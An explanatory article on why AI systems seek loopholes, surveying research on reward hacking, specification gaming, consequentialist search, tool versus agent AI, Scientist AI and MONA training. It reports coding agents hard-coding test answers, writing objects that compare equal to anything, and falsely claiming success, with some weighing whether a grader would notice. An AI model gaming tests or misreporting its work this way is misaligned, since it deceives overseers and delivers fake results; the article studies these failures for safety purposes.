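# Outcome-directed search as the precondition for AI loophole-seeking

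## What loophole-seeking is and how AI systems choose outputs

In artificial intelligence, loophole-seeking means reaching a blocked or unintended result by a route that the stated rules permit or fail to cover. Many current examples come from coding agents, which are language models that can read and write files and run programs. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave such agents twenty small Python tasks, each with a written specification, four tests that agreed with it and a fifth that contradicted it. In one task, the agent had to write the factorial function, for which factorial(5) is 120, but the fifth test required 100. Ozer and Nti told each agent to follow the specification, said that they would accept the task when all tests passed, and forbade any change to the test file. Without changing the test file, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash made its program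 return 100 for the input 5. It then reported that all tests passed and that the test file was untouched.

The ban on editing tests did not cover adding a special case to the agent's own code, but doing so violated the specification. Ozer and Nti later reran the tasks with an added sentence instructing agents to follow the specification over a contradicting test, leave that test failing, and report it, and no agent cheated. Ozer and Nti conclude that the original behavior came from an instruction that named a goal and a means without saying which took priority. That is probably right, though the new sentence also explicitly prohibited fitting code to the bad test, which is what most of the agents had done.

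*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) had used the same construction on harder software tasks and found a wider range of tricks. When one test required a value to equal two different strings, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrapped the value in a class that compares equal to any string. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a program count the calls to one of its functions so that the second call could return a different answer. Making the test files read-only prevented models from editing the tests, but these other methods still worked.

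Sometimes the gap is in the wording of the rule. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal and an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. The stronger models noticed the ambiguity and chose the interpretation that suited the goal. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes a milder case in which an agent quotes an instruction not to modify the tests, then decides to "just create a separate test file". Adding a test is ordinary debugging and may have done no harm, but the reasoning still has the form of a loophole because the agent interpreted a rule about changing tests as allowing it to add one.

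Two related terms are common in this literature. Reward hacking means scoring highly on a flawed measure through behavior the designers did not want. Specification gaming is a broader term for satisfying the letter of a task but not its intent. The factorial trick is an example of both.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), describes how loophole-seeking can arise when programmers try to remove bad behavior one penalty at a time. Suppose a system picks option X because X scores highest under some criterion. The programmers dislike X and add a penalty that they believe covers everything of that sort. The system then picks whatever now scores highest, which may well be the "nearest unblocked strategy", the option most like X that escapes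 the penalty.

The article's running example is an imaginary AI whose criterion is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, giving people heroin becomes an option, and it starts to plan that. The programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize the known drugs, and it looks into inventing a new one. They penalize every psychoactive drug that the AI might force on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign that makes people take heroin voluntarily. After a penalty for that, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. The problem seems solved until the AI can rework human brains to produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer edit it.

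$U_i$ is the scoring function in round $i$, and $X_i$ is the best option the system can reach. People object to $X_i$ and add a penalty term $P_i$, which gives $U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$. The new optimum seems acceptable. Then the set of reachable options grows, and the optimum under $U_{i+1}$ shifts to $X_{i+1}$, which differs from $X_i$ by about as much as it takes to avoid $P_i$. This cycle depends on the growth of the option set as much as on the penalty, because the patching would end if the set of options were small and fixed.

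The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why a system's replacement for a banned behavior should be close to the original. The system tried the banned behavior because it scored well, and other high-scoring options are likely to be close by. In the post's example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, gets a rule against breaking white vases, and next breaks a blue one. One commenter objects that a child scolded over a white vase does not conclude that other things are fair game, and that people who write patches for real systems know enough to write broader ones. This objection weakens the vase example but applies less to the coding agents, whose instructions were of a kind that any programmer might write. Another commenter offers a real precedent in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame.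 Several times, when the rules changed, it found a strategy close to its old one.

Arbital lists three preconditions for the effect. One is a rich domain. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer can inspect all nine squares and confirm that no other square can substitute for the center, but nobody can check every chemical and trick that could substitute for heroin. Another is that the programmers lack a complete specification of what they value in the domain. Chess is rich but doesn't meet this condition, because a chess program has an exact test of which final positions count as wins, so its programmers don't have to keep patching their definition of good play. "Poisonous" is one word in English but has no short definition in terms of molecules.

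The remaining precondition is that the system is a consequentialist, meaning that it selects actions for their consequences, "or is conducting some other search" that can find a similar X′ when something blocks X, because X′ also fits the criterion that first led the system to X. A system can therefore meet the precondition without forecasting the effects of its output. For example, a program that captions photographs by choosing the best-fitting word from a long list will output "puppy" if the word "dog" is forbidden, even though it has not predicted what the caption will do to anybody.

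The original account's breadth seems deliberate. In the comments under the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that anyone will build a system to maximize an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions, because the design looks doomed from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, suggests that their real disagreement may be whether advanced systems will "be consequentialists or take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He adds that he will amend the article to trace the problem to consequentialism "and/or bounded maximizing", that is, picking the best option that limited computation can find. The original account therefore allows for workarounds by systems that never consider consequences. The claim that only ranking by consequences gives a system a reason to look for workarounds is stronger.

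### Consequentialist cognition

Yudkowsky's *Consequentialist cognition* defines that property as selecting policies by their predicted consequences. The system does X because it predicts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers. A plainer name for this is ranking by consequences. It takes four steps, which the factorial task can illustrate.

The system forecasts what each candidate action would cause. A function that simply computes factorials would pass four of the five tests, and one with a special case for the input 5 would pass all five. The system also needs a way to rank outcomes, which here puts five passes above four. Then it has to search, because a system with limited computing power cannot evaluate every possible action, as Arbital's *Standard agent properties* notes. One search method, backward chaining, starts from the desired outcome and works out what would produce it, then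 what would produce that, until it reaches something the system can do now. Finally, the system outputs the action whose forecast outcome ranks highest.

Since forecasts are usually uncertain, a bare ordering of outcomes is not enough. The system needs a number $U(o)$ for each outcome $o$, and it chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

If a special case has a one in ten chance of detection, whether it is worth trying depends on how much worse detection is than a failed test, and a ranking of outcomes does not include that information. Some of Ozer and Nti's agents produced reasoning roughly like this. A summary of GPT-5.6's reasoning includes "I wonder if the grader would catch it", and in about a third of the cheating episodes the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. This is some evidence of forecasting but not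 proof, because a model can write down a consideration that did not affect its choice.

Ranking options by their consequences can be narrow or broad. Even a chess program that searches far ahead considers only board positions. People consider consequences across domains. In Yudkowsky's example, someone makes a chess move to win a game, and thereby a tournament, then uses the prize money to rent a car and fetch milk.

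Consequentialist cognition is a way of choosing actions by their expected outcomes, and it works with any preferences. It is distinct from the ethical theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, which holds that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. Someone who believes lying is wrong regardless of the consequences still goes to the airport in order to be in another city later, and a chess program chooses moves by their expected outcomes without any moral view.

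### What an output can be ranked by

A system can also choose between outputs on grounds other than their consequences. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a bridge will be open tomorrow. If the system ranks answers by accuracy, it picks the one most likely to be true. If it ranks them by imitation, it picks what a reference source, such as the clerks who used to answer the telephone, would probably have said, including any mistakes. If it uses a local criterion, such as clarity or politeness, it scores each answer in its context, and the score doesn't depend on anything that happens after someone reads the answer. A system that ranks answers by predicted outcome compares what each would bring about, such as how many cars turn up at the bridge, so it could prefer a false "closed" to a true "open".

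Real systems mix these ways of choosing outputs. A model that accurately predicts human text is also imitating people, and a judge who scores an answer locally may rate it highly because they think it would probably work.

### How developers train language models

Developers apply several of these criteria to the same model, one after another. Olmo 3, a family of models from a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and code for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

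Pretraining comes first and takes most of the training time, about 47 of 56 days for the larger Olmo model. The model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, it reduces the score $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, which compares each prediction with text that already exists. Supervised finetuning, the next stage, applies much the same procedure to example answers, so it too is imitation. The choice of examples can still depend on results. For one set of coding problems, Ettinger and colleagues had another model write up to 16 answers per problem and used test cases to filter them for correctness.

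Preference tuning moves the model toward responses that human or AI judges prefer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) sets out the classic version, in which each item of data holds an instruction $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Developers fit a reward model $r$, a network that outputs a single number, by modeling the probability of the judge's choice as $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They then train the language model toward responses with a high $r$. Ettinger and colleagues used a variant, direct preference optimization, that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The judge usually sees only the instruction and the responses, not what a user later does with them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reward models as proxies for the true objective.

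Outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior led to a good final result. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful ones more probable. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, developers replaced the reward model with a check of correctness partly to prevent reward hacking. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) claims that a reward anchored in verifiable truth pushes a model toward genuine understanding of procedures. The factorial case suggests a limit to this effect, because a unit test establishes only that a given input yields a given output, and a hard-coded answer can pass it as well as a real algorithm can. The reward also arrives at the end of what may be a long series of actions, and it can strengthen behavior that happened to succeed even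 if the model didn't predict the result.

### Where the ranking happens

The training procedure, the trained model or the code around it can rank options by outcome, and an observer can easily mistake which one is doing so. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training procedure the base optimizer and distinguishes what a system was optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. Its example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for an object that would, but does no searching itself.

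A trained model may nevertheless rank options itself when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training could produce a network that does this, for instance one that predicts the results of several plans and picks among them. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer; a plainer term is "learned optimizer". Nobody programs its objective directly, and it may differ from the one the training procedure used.

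A scaffold is the ordinary code around a model that calls it repeatedly, runs its outputs or selects among them. In Zhong and colleagues' simplest setup, the scaffold ran each submission against the tests, sent the failures back to the model and allowed up to ten tries. A scaffold that requested sixteen programs and kept one that passed would rank by outcome even if the model only imitated programmers.

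The special case for factorial(5) could have arisen in three ways. Earlier training may have rewarded similar code. The model may have compared candidate programs by their likely test results while it worked. Or the agent may have revised its program after a failed test, since Ozer and Nti's setup let it run the tests before submitting. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behavior, so we can't tell from the finished program alone where the search took place.

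## The argument that only systems ranking by consequences look for ways around rules

Even when nobody can tell where a search took place, we can ask which systems would gain anything from searching for a loophole. According to one argument, only systems that rank by consequences would. It has five steps:

1. A rule against an action removes that action, but not the result that made it attractive.
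2. In a rich domain, other actions lead to almost the same result, and the rule fails to cover some of them.
3. A system that scores actions by their forecast results gives such a neighbor almost the same score as the forbidden action. With the forbidden action gone, the neighbor comes out on top.
4. A system that scores outputs by accuracy, by likeness to what people do or by a local criterion gives the neighbor no credit for leading to that result.
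5. Therefore only a system that ranks by consequences has an incentive to find the neighbor.

Here, a system has an "incentive" to find the neighbor if finding it would raise the system's score, whether or not the system desires anything. In Yudkowsky's summary of the first three steps, after someone blocks one road to a future, the next-best road is often a very similar one that nobody blocked. Arbital gives a human precedent. When a law forbids a profitable practice and people expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of the law, they very often switch to a practice that the law narrowly fails to cover.

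### A failing test and five ways to deal with it

Suppose that a coding system has to deal with a failing test and has five options. The figures below are invented.

| Action | Predicted chance that the test run passes | Share of skilled engineers who choose it | Imitator's share after a ban on editing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the test | 0.99 | 2% | none |
| Skip the test by configuration | 0.97 | 1% | 1.0% |
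| Special-case the input | 0.95 | 3% | 3.1% |
| Fix the bug | 0.70 | 80% | 81.6% |
| Report failure | 0 | 14% | 14.3% |

A system that ranks actions by the chance of a passing run edits the test. If its developers forbid that, it skips the test by configuration, which lowers the chance of a passing run by only 0.02. If they forbid that too, it special-cases the input. It fixes the bug only after all three are forbidden, because this list contains no other workarounds, whereas a real code repository would offer many more.

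Which result the system ranks actions by matters as much as the fact that it ranks them by results. If it scored actions by the chance that the program ends up working, the three tricks would score close to zero and fixing the bug would rank first from the start. Ranking by consequences is therefore not enough to produce loophole-seeking, though according to the argument it is necessary.

An imitator chooses each action as often as skilled engineers do, so before the ban it uses one of the three tricks 6% of the time. The ban removes the 2% that went to editing tests, and the imitator divides the remaining shares by 0.98 so they add up to one again. It then uses tricks about 4% of the time. Of the two percentage points freed, about 1.6 go to fixing the bug and less than 0.1 to the two remaining tricks. Skipping the test works almost as well as editing it, but this doesn't affect the imitator's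 choices because the calculation doesn't use the column of success figures.

A predictor only reports how likely an action is to succeed. A ban on editing tests doesn't change the chance that an edit would work, so the predictor still outputs 0.99 for it.

### What the argument assumes

The example comes out this neatly because of five premises. If any of them is false, some part of the argument fails.

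1. The score cannot be gamed in its own terms. Suppose that a grader scores patches on how well they read, and that a confident paragraph about root causes raises the score whether or not the patch works. A system that picks the highest-scoring patch will include the paragraph. If its developers ban the paragraph, it will include the nearest thing to it, without having forecast anything. Arbital has a similar case in an early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some bad reason. If its programmers forbid the move, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same bad reason. When this premise is false, step 4 fails, because the neighbor gets credit for resembling the forbidden output in whatever the score measures.

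2. The output does not affect what it is scored on. Suppose that a predictor says a bug will still be there on Friday, and a manager who reads this moves the engineers to other work. The forecast has helped to make itself true. If "fixed by Friday" would have made itself true as well, then accuracy alone does not settle which forecast to give, and whatever does settle it also settles what happens to the bug. Step 4 assumed that a score for accuracy is indifferent to results, and here it isn't.

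3. Training leaves no other search inside the model. A network that developers trained purely to predict might still contain a learned optimizer with a criterion of its own. Yudkowsky's precedent is natural selection, which forecasts nothing but selected for reproduction so hard that it eventually produced people, who do plan. If something like this happened in a predictor, "predictor" would describe how developers trained the model and not how it chooses its outputs, so step 4 would not apply to it.

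4. The imitated source does not itself rank by consequences. Engineers plainly do, at least some of the time. The 4% figure assumed that the ban simply strikes one action off the imitator's list. If the ban is instead part of the instructions, a faithful imitator does what engineers would do after reading it. Suppose that the two engineers in a hundred who would have edited the test now skip it by configuration. Skipping rises to 3%, special-casing stays at 3%, and the imitator's share of tricks is still 6%. The imitator gains nothing by finding the neighbor, but it copies people who do, so the conclusion in step 5 is true of the imitator and gives little protection.

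5. Nothing outside the model selects by outcome. Suppose that a scaffold keeps requesting patches from the imitator until a run passes. After the ban on editing tests, tricks make up about 4% of what the imitator writes but 6.4% of what the scaffold keeps, because tricks pass more often than honest fixes. If the bug is so hard that an honest fix passes only 5% of the time, tricks make up 49% of what the scaffold keeps. A person who reads the predictor's list and takes the highest permitted figure is also selecting by outcome. In both cases the argument may be right about the model and wrong about the whole system.

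With the impossible tests that Zhong and colleagues built, where no honest program can pass, such a scaffold would keep nothing but tricks.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning also conflicts with the last premise, since the training procedure is outside the model and selects by outcome. But the trained model may not itself search. Yudkowsky calls systems "pseudoconsequentialist" if they behave as if they chose actions for their results but make no forecasts. His example is a program that has learned the video game Pong and may only be repeating moves that won before. Such a system depends on its environment staying the same because it does not adjust immediately to change, just as human genes did not when people began to use birth control.

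A coding model whose only trick was a habit of editing tests couldn't find another one after test editing was banned. But training may also have rewarded skipping tests and special-casing them, so a second habit could take over when the first stops working. To an observer, this would look just like a search for the nearest unblocked strategy.

### Karnofsky's tools and agents

An early, related idea is Holden Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organization where Yudkowsky worked, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He complained that the institute took it for granted that advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces this part of the critique, begins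 with the example of Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick its user.

Karnofsky described agents and tools as following different instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. Karnofsky argued that programmers can replace "execute" with "report" wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution. He thought that nearly all existing software already worked this way and that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI. A tool might still misunderstand a question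 and rank the wrong option first, but he saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation" in how it displayed its results.

Karnofsky's tool does rank routes by consequences, since travel time is a consequence of taking a route, but it doesn't choose what to display by the consequences of displaying it. If an engineer asked such a tool how to get the test run to pass, it would rank "edit the test" first, and if she ruled that out, "skip the test by configuration." The second answer is the nearest unblocked strategy, which the tool found by searching over results and labeled honestly. The distinction therefore gives some reason to expect that a tool won't deceive the engineer about the trick, but no reason to expect that it won't find one. The forum post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes a related point about an AI that only answers questions. If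 someone asks it for a plan to cure cancer, the danger may already be in the plan, because the hard part is choosing the plan, not carrying it out.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* focuses on the tool's report to the user, which Karnofsky had treated as harmless. He notes that the only full justification for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search tree of billions of positions, and that people could not check whether a DNA sequence would produce the cancer-curing protein that a tool predicted. If the system were required to produce plans that the user could understand, it would have to model the user and choose among explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, and so would be ranking its own outputs by their consequences.

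Yudkowsky illustrates the risk with an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is soon and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide in response. The prediction proves accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that any particular failure is certain. He objects that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a specification. He writes that if someone offers him a specification, he will ask them to state its vague parts in mathematical terms, and once it is clear enough, he will show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong.

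Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, a forum post from the same year, develops this into an argument about which plans a tool would rank highest. People would stop a plan that began with an obvious murder, so the plan would fail, and a tool that forecast this would rank it low. The high-ranked plans would be ones that people wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. Armstrong concludes that a tool seems slightly safer than an unrestrained agent, "but not by much".

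Whether he is right depends on what the success figures measure, as some commenters under his post worked out. Suppose the tool in the test example scores each entry by the chance that the run passes after the engineer has read the list and acted on it. She always accepts a bug fix, so the fix scores 0.70. If the tool describes the configuration change honestly, she accepts it three times in ten, and it scores 0.97 × 0.3, or about 0.29. If the tool calls it "tidy the test settings", she accepts it nine times in ten, and it scores about 0.87. This way of scoring rewards misleading descriptions. Scoring each action as though somebody had already carried it out removes that incentive, because the description no longer affects the score. Karnofsky seems to have had the second method in mind and Armstrong the first. The second is safer, but someone has to build it deliberately, which supports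 Yudkowsky's complaint about specification.

By 2016, Karnofsky gave the distinction between tools and agents less weight as an explanation of why AI experts didn't worry about alignment. He wrote on the website of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organization he then ran, that he had once guessed the experts must have strong reasons, and had thought this distinction a good candidate. He changed his mind as he got to know the field. His change of view was about the experts, and it leaves open whether the distinction is sound.

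### Bengio and non-agentic AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for building AI that has no preferences about results. It traces reward hacking to the maximization of an imperfectly specified goal, and compares it to a corporation that pursues profit by paying lawyers to find gaps in the tax laws. The paper argues that if developers also give such a system a safety goal, that goal will very likely conflict with the main goal, and the system may look for loopholes in the safety goal to satisfy the main one. This reasoning is much the same as the first three steps of the argument.

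They then ask what a system must lack to be safe. In their account, dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier that gives double weight to one of its classes is also goal-directed, but one trained only to assign accurate probabilities is not. This definition is broader than ranking by consequences, since the weighted classifier doesn't need to forecast the effects of its answers.

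Scientist AI is a proposed system designed to be intelligent without being goal-directed, and to have very little ability to act. One part generates theories that explain its data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Training fits the system to a fixed body of data and does not reward it for anything that happens in the world. Each question has one correct probability given the theories and the data, so in principle the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

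Bengio and his coauthors do not trust imitators in this way. They point out that human text comes from people with goals, and that a model that learns to continue it may learn those goals too. Their system is supposed to treat "someone wrote X" as the observation and infer separately whether X is true. By their definition, a language model that only predicts human text isn't goal-directed. But they say instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make it so, and a scaffold can do the same to an untuned model by putting goals in its input.

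Bengio and his coauthors discuss most of the ways their design could fail. More than one forecast might come true if published, so even a pure predictor could choose among futures. They propose asking for the probability in a hypothetical world where the answer has no influence. They also consider whether a theory containing hidden goals could survive training. Since the system favors short theories, 10 extra bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset, and any loss of predictive accuracy would lower its probability further. But this penalty applies to theories that the system weighs by length, and it isn't obvious that it would also operate inside the neural network that approximates the answers. Bengio and his coauthors call for more research on this threat.

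Requests for plans are harder for the proposal to handle. Bengio and his coauthors acknowledge that if a user asks how to reach a goal that is hard to reconcile with the safety rules, the answer may exploit a loophole, even without any reward. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

For such cases they propose a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates whether an action violates any plausible reading of a rule and blocks it if the probability is too high. "Do not edit the tests" can plausibly mean "do not stop the tests from checking the program", and using a configuration setting to skip a test would violate that reading. The guardrail deals directly with the gap in the rule, whatever produced the action, and is probably the most useful part of the proposal for anyone supervising agents that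 do rank by consequences.

Bengio has since become more confident. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. That summer, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalized the safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero, the organization Bengio helped create to develop the design, says the argument rests on assumptions. The argument covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not misuse or larger agentic systems that include the predictor.

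### A strong claim and a weak one

People who find the argument persuasive may accept the strong claim that a system which doesn't rank by consequences will never seek loopholes, or only the weaker claim that it will do so less often and in milder ways.

The strong claim requires all five premises to hold without exception, so a single counterexample refutes it. A photo-captioning program that outputs "puppy" when "dog" is forbidden seems to be one, because it finds a close substitute without forecasting anything. A defender could reply that the program isn't seeking anything and simply outputs the next word on its list. By that reasoning, the outcome-ranker in the test example isn't seeking anything either, since it simply takes the next action on its list.

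The captioning program does not refute the weak claim. There are two reasons to expect milder loopholes from a system that scores only the output itself. First, its tricks have to be features of the output, such as a flattering tone or a near-synonym. A system that ranks by results can use anything that leads to the result, so the imaginary AI in Arbital's heroin story could move on to hiring helpers and running an advertising campaign. Second, if the system is an imitator, it mostly repeats tricks that people already use. Few engineers would think of GPT-5's object that compares equal to any string, and an imitator would produce it about as rarely as they do.

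Neither reason sets a firm limit, because text can do a great deal of harm and an imitator of clever, unscrupulous people would have many tricks to copy. The weak claim is also about degree, so measured rates of loophole use can support or undermine it in a way that reasoning about incentives cannot.

Yudkowsky's position is compatible with the weak claim. He writes that attempts to remove consequentialism from AI aren't automatically doomed but are harder than they sound, partly because much of an advanced system's usefulness comes from planning. Karnofsky made a strong claim about deception in a tool's display but none about the plans it would find. Bengio and his coauthors aim at something close to the strong claim for an ideal predictor, but treat agency as a matter of degree and add guardrails in case the ideal isn't reached.

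How many existing systems either claim covers depends on whether preference tuning counts as ranking by consequences. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says it does, on the grounds that training a model to please people teaches it to "care" about the effects of its outputs. But a judge who sees only the instruction and the responses applies a local criterion, even if the model learns something else from the scores.

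## Telling a local criterion from a ranking by consequences

Preference tuning is hard to classify from its name alone. A judge may score one reply or a whole conversation, and training may credit a reply only with its own score or also with the scores of later replies. The names of most training methods omit such details, so what counts toward each action's score is a better guide to whether a method ranks by consequences.

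### What an action's score includes

In reinforcement learning, a system works in steps. At step $i$ it is in a state $s_i$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s_i, a)$. Myopic (short-sighted) training looks for the action with the highest immediate reward:

$$\arg\max_a\; r(s_i, a)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards that the system can expect afterwards:

$$\arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right] \right)$$

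Here $T$ is the last step, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible futures, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0, the second formula reduces to the first. The added term depends on later states, which depend on $a$, so an action can rank highest only because of what it leads to.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a problem and then writes a program, which its developers run against those tests. In this example, with invented figures, a grader gives varied tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.8. The program's reward is the share of tests it passes, which would be 60% of the varied tests or all of the trivial ones. The varied tests have the higher immediate reward (0.9 against 0.8), but the trivial tests lead to the higher total (1.8 against 1.5). The scores are the same under either criterion, but the total also credits the choice of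 tests with the program's later score.

Scoring every step is therefore not enough to make a criterion local. Outcome supervision scores only the final result, while process supervision scores the steps along the way, and some researchers have proposed process supervision as a remedy for reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, object that if training still adds up the step scores, it favors a process that looks good and also sets up a high score later. Two separate choices matter here, and only one combination gives a local criterion:

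| What the score depends on | Training credits an action with its own score only | Training also credits it with later scores |
|---|---|---|
| A judgment of the step | Local criterion | Ranking by consequences |
| What happened after the step | Ranking by consequences | Ranking by consequences |

The size of a step also affects what a local criterion can reward. If an agent writes one line of code per step, the criterion gives it no credit for a line that only becomes useful later. If it writes a whole program in one step, the same criterion can reward an elaborate trick whose parts depend on one another. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

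### Control incentives

Another way to classify a system is by what it could influence to raise its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for decisions, utilities (the quantities the system is supposed to maximize) and other variables. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second.

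In the coding example, the first decision is which tests to write. An arrow runs from that decision to the tests, and arrows run from the tests to the grader's score and the program's pass rate. The second decision, which program to write, also affects the pass rate. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the grader's score and the pass rate are both utilities for the first decision, whereas in myopic training only the grader's score is.

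A system has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by influencing that variable. This requires that the system's decision can affect the variable and that the variable can affect the score. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would gain if its opponent resigned immediately. If the program has no way to cause the resignation, it has no control incentive over it.

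The formal definition compares two utilities. $U$ is what the system gets when it decides optimally. $U_{X_d}$ is what it would get if the variable $X$ took the value that some other decision $d$ would have given it, with the actual decision otherwise unchanged. There is a control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal way of deciding, some possible situation and some alternative $d$ give

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{situation}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{situation}]$$

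Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility. Even with such a chain, there may be no incentive in a particular case, because the effect may be zero. With myopic training, the tests still affect the pass rate, but the pass rate is no longer a utility for the first decision, so the agent has no control incentive over it when it writes the tests.

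Purely myopic training has an obvious drawback, which is that preparatory work earns nothing at the time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore combine it with a second reward, an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. They call the method MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, a MONA agent looks for

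$$\arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

The foresight in this objective comes from the overseer, who must give approval without seeing how the action turned out.

In Farquhar and colleagues' diagram, an action $a_i$ affects the state $s_i$, which affects the next state, and so on. By their Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent choosing $a_i$ has a control incentive over $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step $i$ to the end.

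The proof follows the arrows from an action to the rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a chain $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$ reaches the reward at every later step $j$. In MONA, the later rewards are not utilities for $a_i$ and do not lead to any, so no chain through a later state gives the agent an incentive. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making an action look more useful than it is. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step.

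A system can also affect a variable that it has no incentive to control. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender that chooses posts for a user. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks. If the recommender's utility is the number of clicks, it has a control incentive over the user's opinions. Its designers can remove this incentive by instead rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but only as a side effect. A later version of Carey and colleagues' paper adds a separate category, impact incentives, for variables that a system affects, intentionally or not.

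### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, MONA, in three small environments they built to invite multi-step reward hacking. In a multi-step hack, at least two steps are necessary for the high score. In each environment, they compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards. The methods differed in how far training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

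The first environment was a version of the coding example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem, and another copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The agent then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that passed. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

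After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the setup heavily. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA received less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests that the agents had not written.

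This is good evidence that passing the second reward back to the first action produced the trivial tests, but weaker evidence that MONA teaches good test-writing. Since the grader did not score coverage, the immediate reward did little to favor varied tests. The MONA agent probably wrote varied tests because Gemini already tended to, and a model that started out writing trivial tests might have kept writing them under MONA.

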